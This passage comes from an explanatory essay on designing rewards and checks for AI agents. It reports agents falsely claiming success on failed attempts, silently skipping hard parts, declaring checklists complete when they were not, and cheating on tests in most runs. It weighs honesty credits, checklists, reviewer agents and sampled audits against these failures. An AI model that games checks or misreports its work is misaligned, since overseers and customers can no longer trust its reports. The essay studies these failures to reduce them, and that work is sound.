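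Rewarding a model directly for admitting failure can make it do so more often, but only if it still sometimes admits failure. Feng and colleagues instead penalised the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. This roughly halved the variation between runs, but the small model solved fewer puzzles. A larger model falsely claimed success in 14% of its failures, down from 27%, and solved slightly more puzzles.

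The earlier example of a silent omission shows how large a direct reward for admitting missing work might need to be. The agent averaged 0.8 by silently skipping the hard part and 0.6 by trying it and hiding any failure. Suppose it now gets a reward of c for admitting that the part is missing. If it tries the part, succeeds half the time and admits its failures, it averages 0.5 + 0.5c, which is more than 0.8 when c is above 0.6.

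A credit that large also makes giving up attractive. At c = 0.7, the agent gets 0.7 for admitting at once that it hasn't done the hard part, and 0.85 for trying first. If the attempt adds a length penalty of more than 0.15, the agent does better by not trying. Catching more silent omissions allows a smaller credit, so rewards for honesty work best alongside better checks.

### Checklists and second reviewers

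Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can make it harder for an agent to stop early. In the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes doing this with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Telling the agent to be thorough often had little effect. Giving it a checklist to complete before stopping helped somewhat, and having a second agent review the work helped more.

Greenblatt also used software that kept the agent running until it declared the checklist complete. Sometimes it made the declaration falsely.

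Adding a separate planning agent, which split the work into smaller tasks and assigned anything missing, helped further. The final setup mostly solved the early stopping but made the work slower and more bloated.

With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made overall results worse because the agent spent too much time on unproductive steps. Without one, it skipped parts of the work. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist with separate checks afterwards. The essay doesn't measure the extra time, so a company would have to run a comparison on its own tasks.

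### Leaving some work unscored

The theory of weak incentives suggests not scoring the easily measured part of a task when the rest is essential. Matter's results with Repo2Run, another existing system, offer some support for a similar approach to instructions. Repo2Run's prompt stressed passing the tests, and the system repeated a reminder to do so after every step. Even with the strict ban and the reporting tool, the agent cheated in 13 of 16 runs. It cheated in none when Matter removed the reminder and replaced the prompt with one that emphasized the tests less. Matter made both changes together, so either could have been responsible.

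Feng and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about going further, because behaviour that training leaves unscored may turn out well in one run and badly in the next. Removing a bad score stops it from misdirecting the agent's effort, but doesn't ensure that the agent does the unmeasured work.

Doing without scores can cause practical problems. A company with 100,000 closed tickets a month can't read them all, and without scores it may not notice when a new version of its agent is worse than the last one. It also needs some basis for choosing between suppliers and paying them.

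The company can measure an agent's work without rewarding each completion, though. If it checks 400 randomly chosen closed tickets, it can estimate the share that were really solved to within about five percentage points, whether the total is 10,000 or 100,000. At ten minutes each, the checks take about 67 hours. That is practical for a large support operation but perhaps not for a small firm. Comparing five agents would take five times as long, because each needs its own sample.

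If managers use the estimate to choose agents, it becomes a target too. But an agent can't raise it just by closing more tickets, because the checkers judge whether problems were solved. The scale objection is therefore a strong argument for having some measurement, but a weaker one for scoring each task.

The case for counting completed tasks instead of reviewing them is weakest for the tasks that a count is most likely to neglect, because there are usually few of them. A firm could pay a fixed price for each password reset and leave the investigation of its supplier's overcharging unscored. A manager can't read thousands of password conversations, but can spend an hour reading one investigation and checking its main figures against the invoices.
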